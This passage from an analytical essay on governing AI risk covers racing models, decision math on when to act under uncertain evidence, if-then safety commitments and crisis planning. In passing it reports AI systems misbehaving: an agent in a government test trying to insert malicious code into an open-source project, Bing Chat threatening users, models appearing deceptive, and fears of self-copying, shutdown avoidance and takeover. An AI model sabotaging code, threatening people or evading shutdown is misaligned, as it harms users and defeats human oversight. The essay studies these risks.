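Many AI incidents can be interpreted both ways. When an agent in the British government's test tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, the maintainer refused it. One reader could conclude that the project's defences had worked, and another that they had depended on a single person's judgement. Readers are more likely to reach the second conclusion if an investigation describes what would have happened had the maintainer accepted the code. However, the experiments were on individuals, and a company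 with a good process for reviewing incidents may do better.

### Would a warning shot slow a race?

Companies could also interpret a warning correctly and still not slow down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals that are racing to deploy AGI. The winner takes the whole prize if the system is safe, and both suffer equally if it is not. In the simplest version, the payoffs are

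deploying first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

rival deploys first = −(1 − π)D

where V is the value of the prize, π is the probability that the system is safe, D is the harm that a catastrophe would do to each side, and I is the cost of deploying. The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it has no effect on which payoff is larger. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose the prize is worth 30, the system has an 80% chance of being safe and deployment costs 10.

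- If a catastrophe would cost each side 100, deploying first is worth 24 − 20 − 10 = −6, and letting the rival deploy first is worth −20.
- If a warning shot convinces both sides that a catastrophe would cost 200, the payoffs become −26 and −40.

Deploying first is better by 14 in both cases, even though both sides expect to lose. A warning shot can speed up the race if each side believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If each side thinks its own system is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe, the added incentive to deploy first is 10 when a catastrophe means a loss of 100, and 20 when it means a loss of 200.

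The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy if you don't. If neither side deployed, each would get zero, which is better than −6. Tan contrasts the model with a 2025 RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. A warning shot that raised both sides' estimate of the harm could therefore help a great deal if it came early and each side could check that the other was holding back.

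Tan's formulas also imply that a warning's effect depends on what developers learn from it. Learning that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought does not change their decision, but learning that their systems are much less likely to be safe may lead them to wait. If the chance of safety is 30% instead of 80%, and a catastrophe still costs the original 100, deploying first is worth −71 and letting the rival go first is worth −70. Deploying first is worth less because the prize is now too unlikely to cover the cost of deployment.

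Real developers have been somewhat more cautious than the rivals in Tan's model. OpenAI paused training and delayed a release after its incidents in 2026, despite close competition. The breach had consequences that fell mainly on OpenAI, including demands from state attorneys general, and consequences of that kind do not cancel out of a developer's decision. Pausing for weeks is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the lead at the last moment, which is the decision Tan models.

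Tan concludes that a warning shot will slow the race only if it leads governments to change the payoffs. One proposal is to make developers set aside money they would forfeit if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. In the original example, an expected penalty of more than 14 would make waiting the better choice. Another proposal is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize, and 30% would be enough in the example. Tan accepts that no company could post enough money to cover the full cost of a global catastrophe, but even a smaller deposit would reduce the incentive to rush. The penalty has to apply as soon as a developer deploys an uncertified system, because after the worst outcomes there might be nobody left to collect it.

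## How much evidence should be required before acting?

If a government acts on thin evidence of a possible danger from AI, it may lock in measures that are useless or harmful. If it waits for conclusive evidence, AI may cause harm before it acts. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. They say it arises because the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while researchers need time to collect evidence about the effects and a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. They don't recommend how governments should resolve it.

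### When is it worth waiting?

Suppose a danger has a 5% chance of being real and would cause a loss of 1,000 if it is. A government can act now at a cost of 20 and avoid 80% of that loss. Acting now saves 40 on average (5% of 800), so after subtracting the cost, the government is better off by 20 than if it did nothing.

The government could also wait for a signal. Suppose for now that the signal is perfect, so it always appears if the danger is real and never otherwise. The government then pays the 20 only in the 5% of cases where it needs to, but it acts later.

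- If late action still avoids 80% of the loss, waiting is worth 5% × (800 − 20) = 39.
- If late action avoids only 20%, waiting is worth 5% × (200 − 20) = 9.

Acting early and waiting are equally good if late action avoids 42% of the loss, since 5% × (420 − 20) = 20. Waiting is the worse choice only if late action avoids less than this, which is little more than half of what early action avoids. The threshold is this low because waiting usually saves the government from paying for protection it doesn't need.

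The chance of danger matters just as much. If it is 1% instead of 5%, acting now loses money on average, and waiting is the better choice in both cases.

| Choice | 5% chance of danger | 1% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 20 | −12 |
| Wait, and late action avoids 80% | 39 | 7.8 |
| Wait, and late action avoids 20% | 9 | 1.8 |

With a perfect signal, acting now is better than waiting if

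p × extra loss from delay > (1 − p) × cost of acting,

where p is the chance that the danger is real. If late action avoids 20% of the loss instead of 80%, delay adds 600 to the loss. A measure that costs 20 is then worth taking at once if the chance of danger is above about 3%. If the measure costs 200, the chance has to be above 25%. A government should therefore ask for much stronger evidence before it adopts an expensive measure than before it adopts a cheap one.

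### Which of these numbers are different for AI?

| Input | Pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger | Earlier outbreaks give a rough base rate | No base rate for the most severe risks |
| Size of the loss | Earlier pandemics give a range | From individual frauds to human extinction |
| Cost of acting | Low for stockpiles, very high for lockdowns | Low for disclosure, high for a long pause |
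| Effect of late action | Still large, but it shrinks every week | Large for some risks, perhaps almost none for others |
| Signal | Arrives late, but almost always arrives | May be ambiguous, hidden or missing |

Late action against COVID-19 still did a lot of good, although acting a week sooner would probably have saved many more lives. With AI, how much late action helps depends on the system. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues note that users can also remove its safeguards more easily. If people lost control of an AI system, late action might prevent almost none of the damage.

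The possible loss also has a much wider range. If the loss in the example is 100,000 instead of 1,000, and late action still avoids only 20% of it, acting now is better at any probability above about 0.03%. For the most extreme risks, whether to act now can therefore depend on a probability too small for anyone to check.

A late signal reduces what the government can still prevent. If the signal is also ambiguous, the government will miss some real dangers and respond to some that do not exist. Suppose the signal is as good as the credit gap was for banking crises, with a 70% chance of an alarm if the danger is real and 15% if it is not. If late action avoids 80% of the loss, waiting is then worth about 24 instead of 39. To justify the wait, late action must avoid at least 67% of the loss, up from 42%, which makes it nearly as effective as early action.

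The case for waiting is weaker still when a danger may give no warning. If half of all real dangers give none, waiting is worth 19.5, slightly less than the 20 from acting at once, even if late action is as effective as early action and there are no false alarms. People who expect dangerous AI systems to conceal their aims therefore have a consistent reason to want action before there is clear evidence, though the conclusion is only as good as their reasons for expecting concealment.

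Uncertainty about the remedy, however, strengthens the case for waiting. The example assumes that early action works. If there is only an even chance that it does, the expected saving falls to 20, which is also what the measure costs, so acting now gains nothing on average. Waiting may also give researchers time to find a better measure.

### Should costly AI rules need strong evidence?

In September 2024, during a dispute over a California bill on advanced AI, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard. They warned that major legislation could do more harm than good if lawmakers did not understand the risks it was meant to address. They also wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk AI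 adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

One of their examples was the use of computing power to decide which models a law covers. The European Union's AI Act and an American executive order of the time both set thresholds for the computing power used to train a model, and the researchers saw no solid evidence for the numbers chosen. This criticism is stronger now because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, developers can make a model more capable by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer, which a training threshold does not count. Such a rule could stay in force for years while more and more of the models it was meant to cover fall outside it.

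In the meantime, the researchers called for more transparency, early warning systems, and a plan that matches possible developments to policy responses. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, Bommasani says the group's later work aims to use policy to produce evidence faster, so that a lack of good evidence does not paralyse governments.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the existing evidence is biased, so a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect certain risks. Companies disclose selectively, for instance. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it, so other developers could not learn from the mistake.

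Some harms are also hard to measure. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make hostile statements about a group of people, but subtler biases remain in the words and ideas it associates with that group. Other harms have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it broke up on its tenth in 1986, killing the crew. Before then, a regulator who relied only on its flight record would have had no accident to cite. Casper and colleagues think the earlier successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

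Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues found that the 2024 statement did not disclose the company ties of five of its seventeen signatories. An updated version acknowledged that some affiliations were missing but still did not list them. These ties are a good reason to read the statement more carefully, but they do not make its argument wrong. The comparison with tobacco is also limited, because people were already dying from smoking when the industry asked for more proof, whereas the most severe harms feared from AI have not yet happened.

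The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process regulation produces the missing evidence.

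The act-or-wait example supports both positions, because a measure that costs 200 is justified only by a much higher chance of danger than one that costs 20. People still disagree about which measures count as highly committal. A threshold based on computing power is a poor basis for banning a model, but Casper and colleagues consider it acceptable for deciding who has to register with the government, since a badly chosen threshold would at worst create some unnecessary paperwork.

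### Can disclosure rules help before anyone agrees on the danger?

Suppose the government in the example spends 2 now on information and preparation, and this raises the share of the loss that late action avoids from 20% to 60%. If the chance of danger is 5%, preparing and then waiting is worth 5% × (600 − 20) − 2 = 27, which is better than acting now (20) or waiting unprepared (9). If the chance is 1%, it is worth 3.8, still the best of the three. Two officials who put the chance of danger at 5% and 1% can therefore agree to prepare. The result depends on the preparation working and the signal arriving.

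Disclosure duties are the simplest preparation of this kind. Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures that would produce evidence without requiring agreement on which risks matter most. Besides incident reporting, which several laws now require, the measures include registering advanced models, having outsiders assess risks, documenting how to shut a system down and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen and the United States one. California and New York have since passed laws that cover some of the others.

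The burden is fairly light, partly because large developers had already promised to take some of these steps. Companies may worry that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if lawmakers found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

A more serious weakness is that disclosure rules can discourage companies from finding or recording bad news. Lawyers already advise companies to be careful about what engineers write down, because an opponent in court may use an email about a design flaw as evidence. Casper and colleagues would therefore let courts compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors, so that a company with unusually thin records would look worse. Disclosure also prevents harm only if someone with the power to act reads what companies disclose. Before the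 Hugging Face breach, for example, some of OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' message board, but nobody acted on it in time.

### Deciding in advance what would trigger action

An if-then commitment is a promise to take certain precautions if a model turns out to have a certain capability, and to delay the model if the precautions are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives the example of a model that could guide a non-expert through making a chemical or biological weapon (*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The developer would have to make sure that users could not get such advice from the model and that terrorists were very unlikely to be able to steal its weights.

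People who expect this capability soon can accept such a commitment because they expect it to bring strong precautions before long. People who doubt the capability will ever arrive can accept it too, because they expect it to require little more than some tests. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argued in 2024 that the approach is evidence-based because no restrictions apply until the evidence appears.

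The idea has spread quickly. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of those frameworks are based on if-then commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) finds similar requirements in Californian and New York law and in the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. In China, a voluntary framework from a Shanghai laboratory and the organisation Concordia AI uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks.

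Warnings need to come early because tests are imprecise and precautions take time to build. But an earlier trigger also produces more false alarms, as the BIS researchers found when they lowered the threshold for their credit gap. Each false alarm delays a useful product or wastes money on unneeded protection, and a company that has gone through several may take the next alarm less seriously.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023. In February, Anthropic (2026) reported that the policy's thresholds had been much more ambiguous in practice than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but its results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available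 by the time such trials end.

This is a real case of the late and ambiguous signal in the worked example. Anthropic adopted the stricter precautions anyway. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made for a weak argument. Other developers also added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. When a commitment is worded "if we cannot rule out the capability" instead of "if the model has the capability", uncertainty leads to more caution but also to more false alarms.

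Another weakness is that the company that would pay for the precautions also decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very expensive measures or even a pause. In February the company dropped its commitment to pause, arguing that a pause would put it behind less careful competitors. It kept its existing precautions and promised regular public reports on risk. Williams and Freund came to see the change as more honest than retaining a promise the company would not have kept. But they note that it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that the company largely assesses its own performance.

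In November, Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. According to a company filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A forecast can trigger precautions before a dangerous model exists, which helps when evidence of danger arrives late. But relying on forecasts also brings back the disputes over prediction that if-then commitments were supposed to avoid. Meeting the threshold also had milder consequences than it might once have had, since by Williams and Freund's account, Anthropic's main response under the February policy is a promise to pursue goals that it sets for itself.

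People may also fail to act on triggers they would once have accepted. The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment someone might have made in 2020, such as to pause AI development if a model appeared deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have now done such things, or nearly done them, and that companies should therefore pause. Nobody made this commitment in 2020, and a trigger chosen in hindsight can be made to fit almost any conclusion. The trigger might also have been a bad one, because a model can appear deceptive in a contrived test without being dangerous. But the post does identify a real risk that people will raise their standard of proof each time the evidence comes close to meeting it.

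According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, if-then commitments work best against a small number of separate, preventable catastrophes. They are much less useful for damage that builds up over many small incidents, because there is no obvious moment to act. The paper also predicts that voluntary commitments will fail in the long run without regulation and probably international coordination.

### Preparing for many possible crises

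Governments often rank risks by likelihood and severity and prepare for those at the top. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) calls this "predict-then-act" planning and argues that it suits AI badly. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Britain's national security assessment also leaves out emerging risks that lie more than two years ahead or seem extremely unlikely, so it can miss the AI risks that are hardest to predict.

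The alternative is "monitor-and-adapt" planning, which Dutch flood planners already use. A government prepares for a wide range of futures, chooses signs to watch for and revises its plans when one appears. For example, it might imagine that an unreleased AI model has copied itself to rented computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, it can ask who would notice, which agency would be responsible and whether anyone would have the legal power to shut the computers down.

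Mengesha and colleagues tested a version of this method on biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and the concentration of power. To avoid choosing only familiar scenarios, they varied three features of each kind of crisis, such as whether someone had caused it deliberately, giving eight scenarios of each kind. They then rated how much various government capabilities would help in each scenario. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every strategy they considered, including avoiding harmful side effects and insuring against the worst cases. The exception was a strategy of counting only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright. There, the ability to contain AI systems already in use ranked first because it was decisive in 32% of scenarios, compared with 4% for mobilising institutions.

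If this pattern holds, governments could start building the most widely useful capabilities before they agree on how likely each danger is. The evidence is still thin, because the research team did the ratings itself, covered only 13 of 65 capabilities and had at most two ratings for each. The ranking therefore illustrates the method but is not yet a reliable guide to spending.

Monitor-and-adapt planning also depends on visible signposts, and officials may disagree about whether they have reached one. Preparing for many futures can become expensive, since every scenario suggests another capability to build and maintain. Broad preparation may help least with the threats that are least likely to produce a clear signal. In the pilot, existing institutions could provide some of what responding to a biological attack or cyberattack would require, but they were much less ready for loss of control.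 Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them.

If each of those 12 capabilities had an independent 90% chance of working when a government needed it, all of them would work only 28% of the time. If a complete response avoided 80% of the loss and an incomplete one avoided none, late action would avoid only about 23% of the loss on average, well below the 42% at which waiting breaks even in the example. At a 5% chance of danger, the government would do better to act before the signal arrives, provided it has an early measure that works and costs as little as the example assumes.

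## Do failures of collective reasoning matter more for AI than in past crises, or less?

Bad reasoning about a danger makes little difference if the evidence never reached decision-makers, or if they would have done nothing even with better reasoning. A fair comparison between AI and past crises therefore has to estimate how much the chance of an adequate response would rise if people drew the best possible conclusions from the evidence they had.

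### How much would perfect reasoning be worth?

Suppose that a danger is real. Let b be the chance that decision-makers recognise it in time, and a the chance that they then act adequately. The chance of an adequate response is b × a. If b* is the best chance of timely recognition that the evidence allows, then

gain from perfect reasoning = (b* − b) × a.

A response can be slow because misreading the evidence keeps b below b*, because missing evidence lowers b* itself, or because a lack of will or capacity lowers a.

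The figures below are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the situation.

| Case | b | b* | a | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| AI, readable evidence | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| AI, evidence missing | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| AI, readable evidence, but in a race | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

In a pandemic, rising counts of cases and deaths eventually convince most governments, so perfect reasoning helps little. If the signs of danger from AI are available but take skill to interpret, perfect reasoning helps four times as much. It helps very little if the signs are hidden or don't exist, or if competitors see the danger and keep racing.

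Perfect reasoning can add little even when governments usually fail to respond adequately. In the pandemic case, they respond adequately only 32% of the time. Perfect reasoning would add 6 percentage points, while doubling a to 0.8 would add 32. Good reasoning would also help governments waste less effort on imaginary dangers, a benefit the formula leaves out because it covers only real ones.

*What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay from the research group Forethought, comes closest to a published estimate of how far better collective reasoning would reduce the risk from AI. It argues that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", because the vast majority of powerful people don't want a takeover but many underestimate the danger. It estimates that the chance of a takeover would more than halve if people had reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about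 the risk.

That requires a much higher value of a than the table uses. Suppose an adequate response removes the danger completely. With readable evidence and a at 0.4, perfect reasoning raises the chance of an adequate response from 12% to 36%, so the chance of disaster falls from 88% to 64%, a reduction of about a quarter. For perfect reasoning to halve the chance of disaster, a would have to be above two-thirds. Even if nobody recognised the danger now and everyone would with perfect reasoning, a would have to be at least one-half. A value that high is plausible if governments would stop racing once they all put the chance of a takeover at, say, 20%. People who doubt that will expect much less from better reasoning.

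### Mistaken beliefs that events do not correct

Officials who dismissed COVID-19 in February 2020 found it very hard to go on doing so in March. But a mistaken belief about loss of control of AI might survive until it was too late to act. On this argument, the quality of decision-makers' reasoning matters more for AI, because they have to reach the right answer without events pushing them towards it.

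*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a subject with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Results from the 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk support this. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The superforecasters did poorly on AI. They gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while domain experts gave 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6%.

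Over all 38 questions, which included energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Institute found no correlation between how accurate people had been and how much long-term risk they expected. The results therefore give little reason to think that the experts are also the better guide to extinction risk. Three years of events had shown that many forecasters were wrong about AI progress, but had barely helped to show who was right about the danger.

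One objection is that missing feedback can preserve exaggerated fear as easily as complacency. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that superforecasters who are generally too optimistic will find out when their ordinary forecasts fail, but specialists in catastrophe may never learn that they are too pessimistic. It also notes that people who expect more biological catastrophes tend to expect more catastrophes from AI and nuclear weapons, even where the risks seem unrelated. This suggests that their estimates partly reflect a general outlook.

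If specialists do lean towards alarm, they will seldom miss a real danger. If decision-makers also listen to them, the true value of b could be well above 0.3, and perfect reasoning would add less. Its main benefit might then be fewer false alarms, which the formula does not count.

### Conclusions that depend on a chain of inference

A health minister can learn a good deal from one number, such as the count of new cases. Nobody can count losses of control over AI that have not happened, so judging the risk of them requires combining claims about what AI systems will be able to do, what they will tend to do and whether people could stop them.

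In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) studied such arguments in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break each argument into its premises, and two people checked the results for thirty speakers. A typical argument had five premises, and in 76% of cases the speaker left at least one unstated. Speakers nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but left about a third of their causal claims implicit.

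On existential risk, the two sides rarely disagreed about present facts. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about how quickly new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. Both spoke as podcast guests, but ministers who consult experts will hear the same arguments.

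Long arguments give people more chances to go wrong. Someone with an independent 90% chance of judging each premise correctly will get all five premises of an argument right only 59% of the time. Raising their accuracy on each premise to 98% would raise that figure to 90%. A modest improvement in reasoning therefore makes a large difference when the conclusion depends on every premise.

This supports the "more" side only if careful people can work out the answer, which is doubtful. The concerned and sceptical groups had eight weeks to debate the chance of an AI catastrophe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The concerned group's estimate moved from 25% to 20% and the sceptics'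 from 0.10% to 0.12%, and many of those who changed their estimates did not credit the arguments they had heard.

The concerned group and the sceptics both put the probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 at about 90%. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

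If skilled and well-informed people can't settle this in eight weeks, the available evidence may not be enough to settle it, and b* could be far below 0.9. Alternatively, at least one group was reasoning badly in a way that debate did not fix, in which case b* could still be high, but nobody has yet shown how to move b towards it.

### Room for wishful thinking

Ambiguous evidence lets people believe what suits them without denying any facts. *AI in 2025*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that AI scores on a test of advanced science questions rose from near-random in April 2023 to over 90% in November 2025. Some people conclude from such results that human-level AI is close. Others reply that scientists do not make discoveries by answering multiple-choice questions. If both views are plausible, as FAR.AI believes, an investor, a minister or a safety campaigner can each choose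 the more convenient one.

Forethought argues that political and self-serving incentives already distort what people believe, but that people often choose the truth when the choice is clear enough. This implies that incentives distort beliefs more when the evidence is unclear, and that clearer analysis could undo some of the distortion. Other people's opinions also influence beliefs. For both groups in the Institute's study, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds.

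But wishful thinking was also common in past crises, for example among the JPMorgan analysts who kept finding signs that house prices were about to stabilise. A more serious objection is that people with a strong interest in not acting may find another excuse once they accept the facts. A company that can no longer call its product safe may argue instead that a competitor's would be worse.

In the formula, a must describe the people whom better reasoning would newly convince, and they may be less willing to act than those already convinced. If only 10% of them would respond adequately, rather than 40%, the gain with readable evidence falls from 0.24 to 0.06, the same as for the pandemic.

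### Did feedback rescue people in the crises we study?

Past crises may also make human judgement look better than it is. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, observes that disasters such as influenza, smallpox and AIDS have occurred many times, and that trial and error in dealing with them has shaped our attitudes to risk. People who compare AI with famous crises mostly choose from disasters of this kind, which left survivors who could see and correct their mistakes.

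Suppose decision-makers recognise 30% of dangers from the early signs alone, and events convince them in time in five-sevenths of the remaining cases. They then recognise 80% overall (0.3 + 0.7 × 5/7). In the table, b is 30% for AI and 80% for a pandemic, though the quality of reasoning is the same in both. Anyone who took the 80% as a measure of how well governments think would greatly overestimate their ability to recognise dangers without such events.

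According to this argument, poor reasoning with good feedback produces a response much like the one to COVID-19. With AI, the same reasoning would produce a lower b, but b* could remain high if the early signs were good enough.

Feedback helped only to a limited extent in past crises. It came too late to stop COVID-19 from becoming a pandemic, and more than a year of market signals did not prepare regulators for the failure of Lehman Brothers. The choice of cases can also bias the comparison in the other direction. Few researchers write about dangers that people recognised early and dealt with, such as the year 2000 computer problem. A list of famous crises therefore overrepresents late responses, and decision-makers may be better at reading early signs than the list suggests. If so, the true b for AI is higher, and the gain from perfect reasoning is smaller.

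The argument also applies to only some AI risks. Fraud and most cyberattacks produce repeated, survivable harm, so their value of b should be closer to that of a pandemic.

### Evidence that no amount of reasoning can supply

The simplest argument that failures of collective reasoning matter less for AI is that people can't draw conclusions from evidence they don't have. Government ministers couldn't have discovered the OpenAI agents' message board by thinking carefully. But some OpenAI staff had seen it, so better reasoning could have made a difference inside the company. So b* can be high for a developer and low for a government at the same time.

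In the table, the gain from good reasoning is 0.24 when the evidence is readable and 0.02 when it is missing, so better evidence makes good reasoning twelve times as valuable. The value of evidence also depends on reasoning. If b stays at 0.3 because nobody can interpret what companies disclose, disclosure achieves nothing.

One reply is that people who reason well would notice the gap in the evidence and try to fill it. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the best questions the two groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would report by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory, and the concerned group said they would worry less if years passed without any. Good reasoners would commission such tests early, and b* would rise as the results came in.

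Decision-makers might also need less evidence than the argument assumes, since a precaution with few downsides can be worth taking before anyone has shown that the danger is real. This reply is weaker when a company can refuse access to the evidence, or when the evidence will not exist until someone has built the dangerous system.

### Would people who saw the danger stop racing?

Governments have often understood a danger and done little about it, as the shortage of protective equipment in 2020 showed. If the same happens with AI, the problem will be a failure to act, and improving collective reasoning will achieve little.

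Competition could push *a* especially low. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some experimental support. Analysts often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. If *a* is 0.05, as in the table, perfect reasoning is worth only 0.03.

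However, racing may itself result from bad reasoning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that states face a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that states may overestimate what they would gain by winning, that racing makes their opponents more likely to race, and that states have better alternatives. On this view, a state that understood its own interests would not race.

A model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises, points to a similar possibility. Two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They race indefinitely when the risk is low and do not race at all when it is high. If real firms behaved like this and were underestimating a high risk, correct beliefs would raise both b and a. Suppose perfect reasoning raised b from 0.3 to 0.9 and a from 0.05 to 0.4. The chance of an adequate response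 would then rise from 0.015 to 0.36, a gain of 0.345, which is the largest in any of these examples.

This depends on how much each side can observe about the other. In the same model, firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace if they can hide their capabilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will increase secrecy and weaken public debate. If so, a race reduces both b* and a, and developers who have judged the risk correctly may still be unable to check that it is safe to slow down.

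### Do people act on imprecise warnings?

The quality of the evidence can also affect collective action directly. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) describes an experiment in which 500 students played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents apiece and up to ten more at €1 apiece, and every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, each member lost €15.

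The experimenters varied how precisely the groups knew the threshold. Its average was always 150 chips.

| What players knew about the threshold | Result in ten groups |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Eight avoided the loss |
| Between 145 and 155 | Four were certain to avoid it, and the other six had at least a 30% chance |
| Between 140 and 160 | None avoided it |
| Between 135 and 165 | None avoided it |
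| Between 100 and 200 | One reduced the chance of loss by 7% |

The sudden change between the second and third rows follows from each player's incentives. If the group is on course to reach the top of the range, a player who keeps back one expensive chip saves 95 cents, the price of the chip minus the 5 cents it would have returned. If the range is 10 chips wide, keeping the chip also raises the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, an expected cost of €1.50, so the player does better to contribute. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chance rises by only 5 points, an expected cost of 75 cents, and the player does better to keep the chip. The saving equals the expected cost when the range is about 15.8 chips wide.

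Everyone in the experiment knew the danger was real, but groups failed because they didn't know exactly where it began. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that uncertainty about the size of the loss had no such effect, although Mengesha, in summarizing this research, treats both kinds as harmful.

A warning that arrives midway can help, but it has to be very precise. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, describe an earlier experiment in which a warning that cut the uncertainty by 70% had no effect, while one that cut it by 90% more than doubled the chance of avoiding the loss. In their new experiment, with 750 people in groups of five, the warning also showed that the threshold was harder to reach than the players had thought.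 Of the groups that knew the exact, harder threshold from the start, 64% reached it, compared with 36% of those given a precise mid-game warning and 28% of those given a less precise one. Groups that faced the harder threshold from the start, with wide uncertainty and no warning, also succeeded 28% of the time, and neither warning led to a statistically significant difference from that rate.

Researchers cannot yet estimate what level of AI capability would be dangerous, let alone estimate it to within 10%. If AI developers behaved like these players, missing evidence would lower both b* and a. With a at 0.05, the gain from perfect reasoning in the missing-evidence case would shrink from 0.02 to 0.0025. But students playing for a few euros are not a close match for companies that can talk for months, sign contracts and face penalties. For cases where uncertainty is large, Barrett and Dannenberg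 suggest enforcement, such as the trade restrictions that helped protect the ozone layer. Rules of that kind could keep the value of a high without precise evidence.

### Early study and a small number of developers

Responding to AI has two advantages over responding to a new virus. Researchers can study weak systems before anyone builds dangerous ones, which was one of Shah's reasons for being more hopeful about AI than about pandemics. And only a few companies build the most advanced systems, so a response doesn't require billions of people to change how they live. Both could raise b well above 0.3, in which case perfect reasoning would add less.

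The effect of having few developers depends on how many of them need to recognise the danger. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 80% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one recognises it is more than 99.9%, which may be enough if a single company can alert governments and governments can restrain the rest. The chance that all five recognise it is only 33%, so b is low if any one careless developer could cause the harm. The developers' judgements are unlikely to be independent, since they train their models in similar ways and share commercial incentives.

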